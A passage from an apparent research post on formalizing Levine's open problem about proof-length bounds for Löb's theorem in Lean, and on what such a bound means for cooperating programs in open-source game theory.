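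The full proof is worth writing once those definitions have held up and someone who knows the theory has reviewed them. Brittany Gelb would be a natural person to ask, since *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) credits her with posts in the sequence. The proof would be most useful for its constants, which determine whether the bound is informative for a realistic number of rounds.

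### An open conjecture

Levine's problem MAIS-01 concerns programs that cooperate if they find a short enough proof that their opponent will cooperate. The argument that two such programs cooperate uses Löb's theorem. For Peano arithmetic, the theorem says that if arithmetic proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*", it also proves *P*. Levine asks how long the proof of *P* has to be when the proof of that conditional has *k* symbols. A bound with explicit constants would help to show how much proof search the programs need.

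Since the problem is open, the author writes only the statement, and the main task is choosing what it should claim. A statement that some bound *F*(*k*) exists would be trivial. There are only finitely many proofs of at most *k* symbols, each ends in one sentence, and Löb's theorem gives a proof of *P* in every relevant case, so *F*(*k*) can be the length of the longest proof needed.

Asking whether a polynomial bound exists is better but may still be too easy. The usual proof of Löb's theorem seems to lengthen the original proof by only a polynomial amount at each step, so a prover might settle that version without producing a number anyone could use. The file should ask for the numbers:

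```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation
def loeb.answer : ℕ × ℕ × ℕ := sorry

theorem loeb : ∀ k P, ProvableWithin k (box P ⟶ P) →
    let (a, b, c) := loeb.answer
    ProvableWithin (a * k ^ b + c) P := by
  sorry
```

A reader then has to confirm that the answer consists of three written numbers. Smaller numbers make a better answer, so several provers can improve on it in turn.

The definition of `box`, which expresses provability inside arithmetic, needs a test lemma, and the ordinary, unbounded version of Löb's theorem would serve. Proving it for the chosen `box` would rule out Rosser's variant of provability, which counts a proof only if no earlier proof establishes the opposite. Arithmetic can prove that no contradiction is provable in Rosser's sense, so Löb's theorem fails for this variant, and the formal problem would have no correct answer if `box` used it. Formalized Formal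 Logic is the obvious library to build on because it already contains Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, though the author may have to add a measure of proof length.

The author can also prove what would follow from an answer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) does this in Lean. Where the outcome of a game between two programs depends on an open question about proof length, the paper proves a theorem that states the dependence. The same project also settled an open problem, the match between a program that defects unless it can prove cooperation and one that cooperates unless it can prove defection. For MAIS-01, a conditional theorem could turn any values of *a*, *b* and *c* into a search limit above which two copies of the program cooperate. As a modest start, Levine proposes running the proof search for two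 particular programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

After that, the author can only publish the file, try each new prover on it with a fixed budget, and reread the statement carefully if one succeeds.
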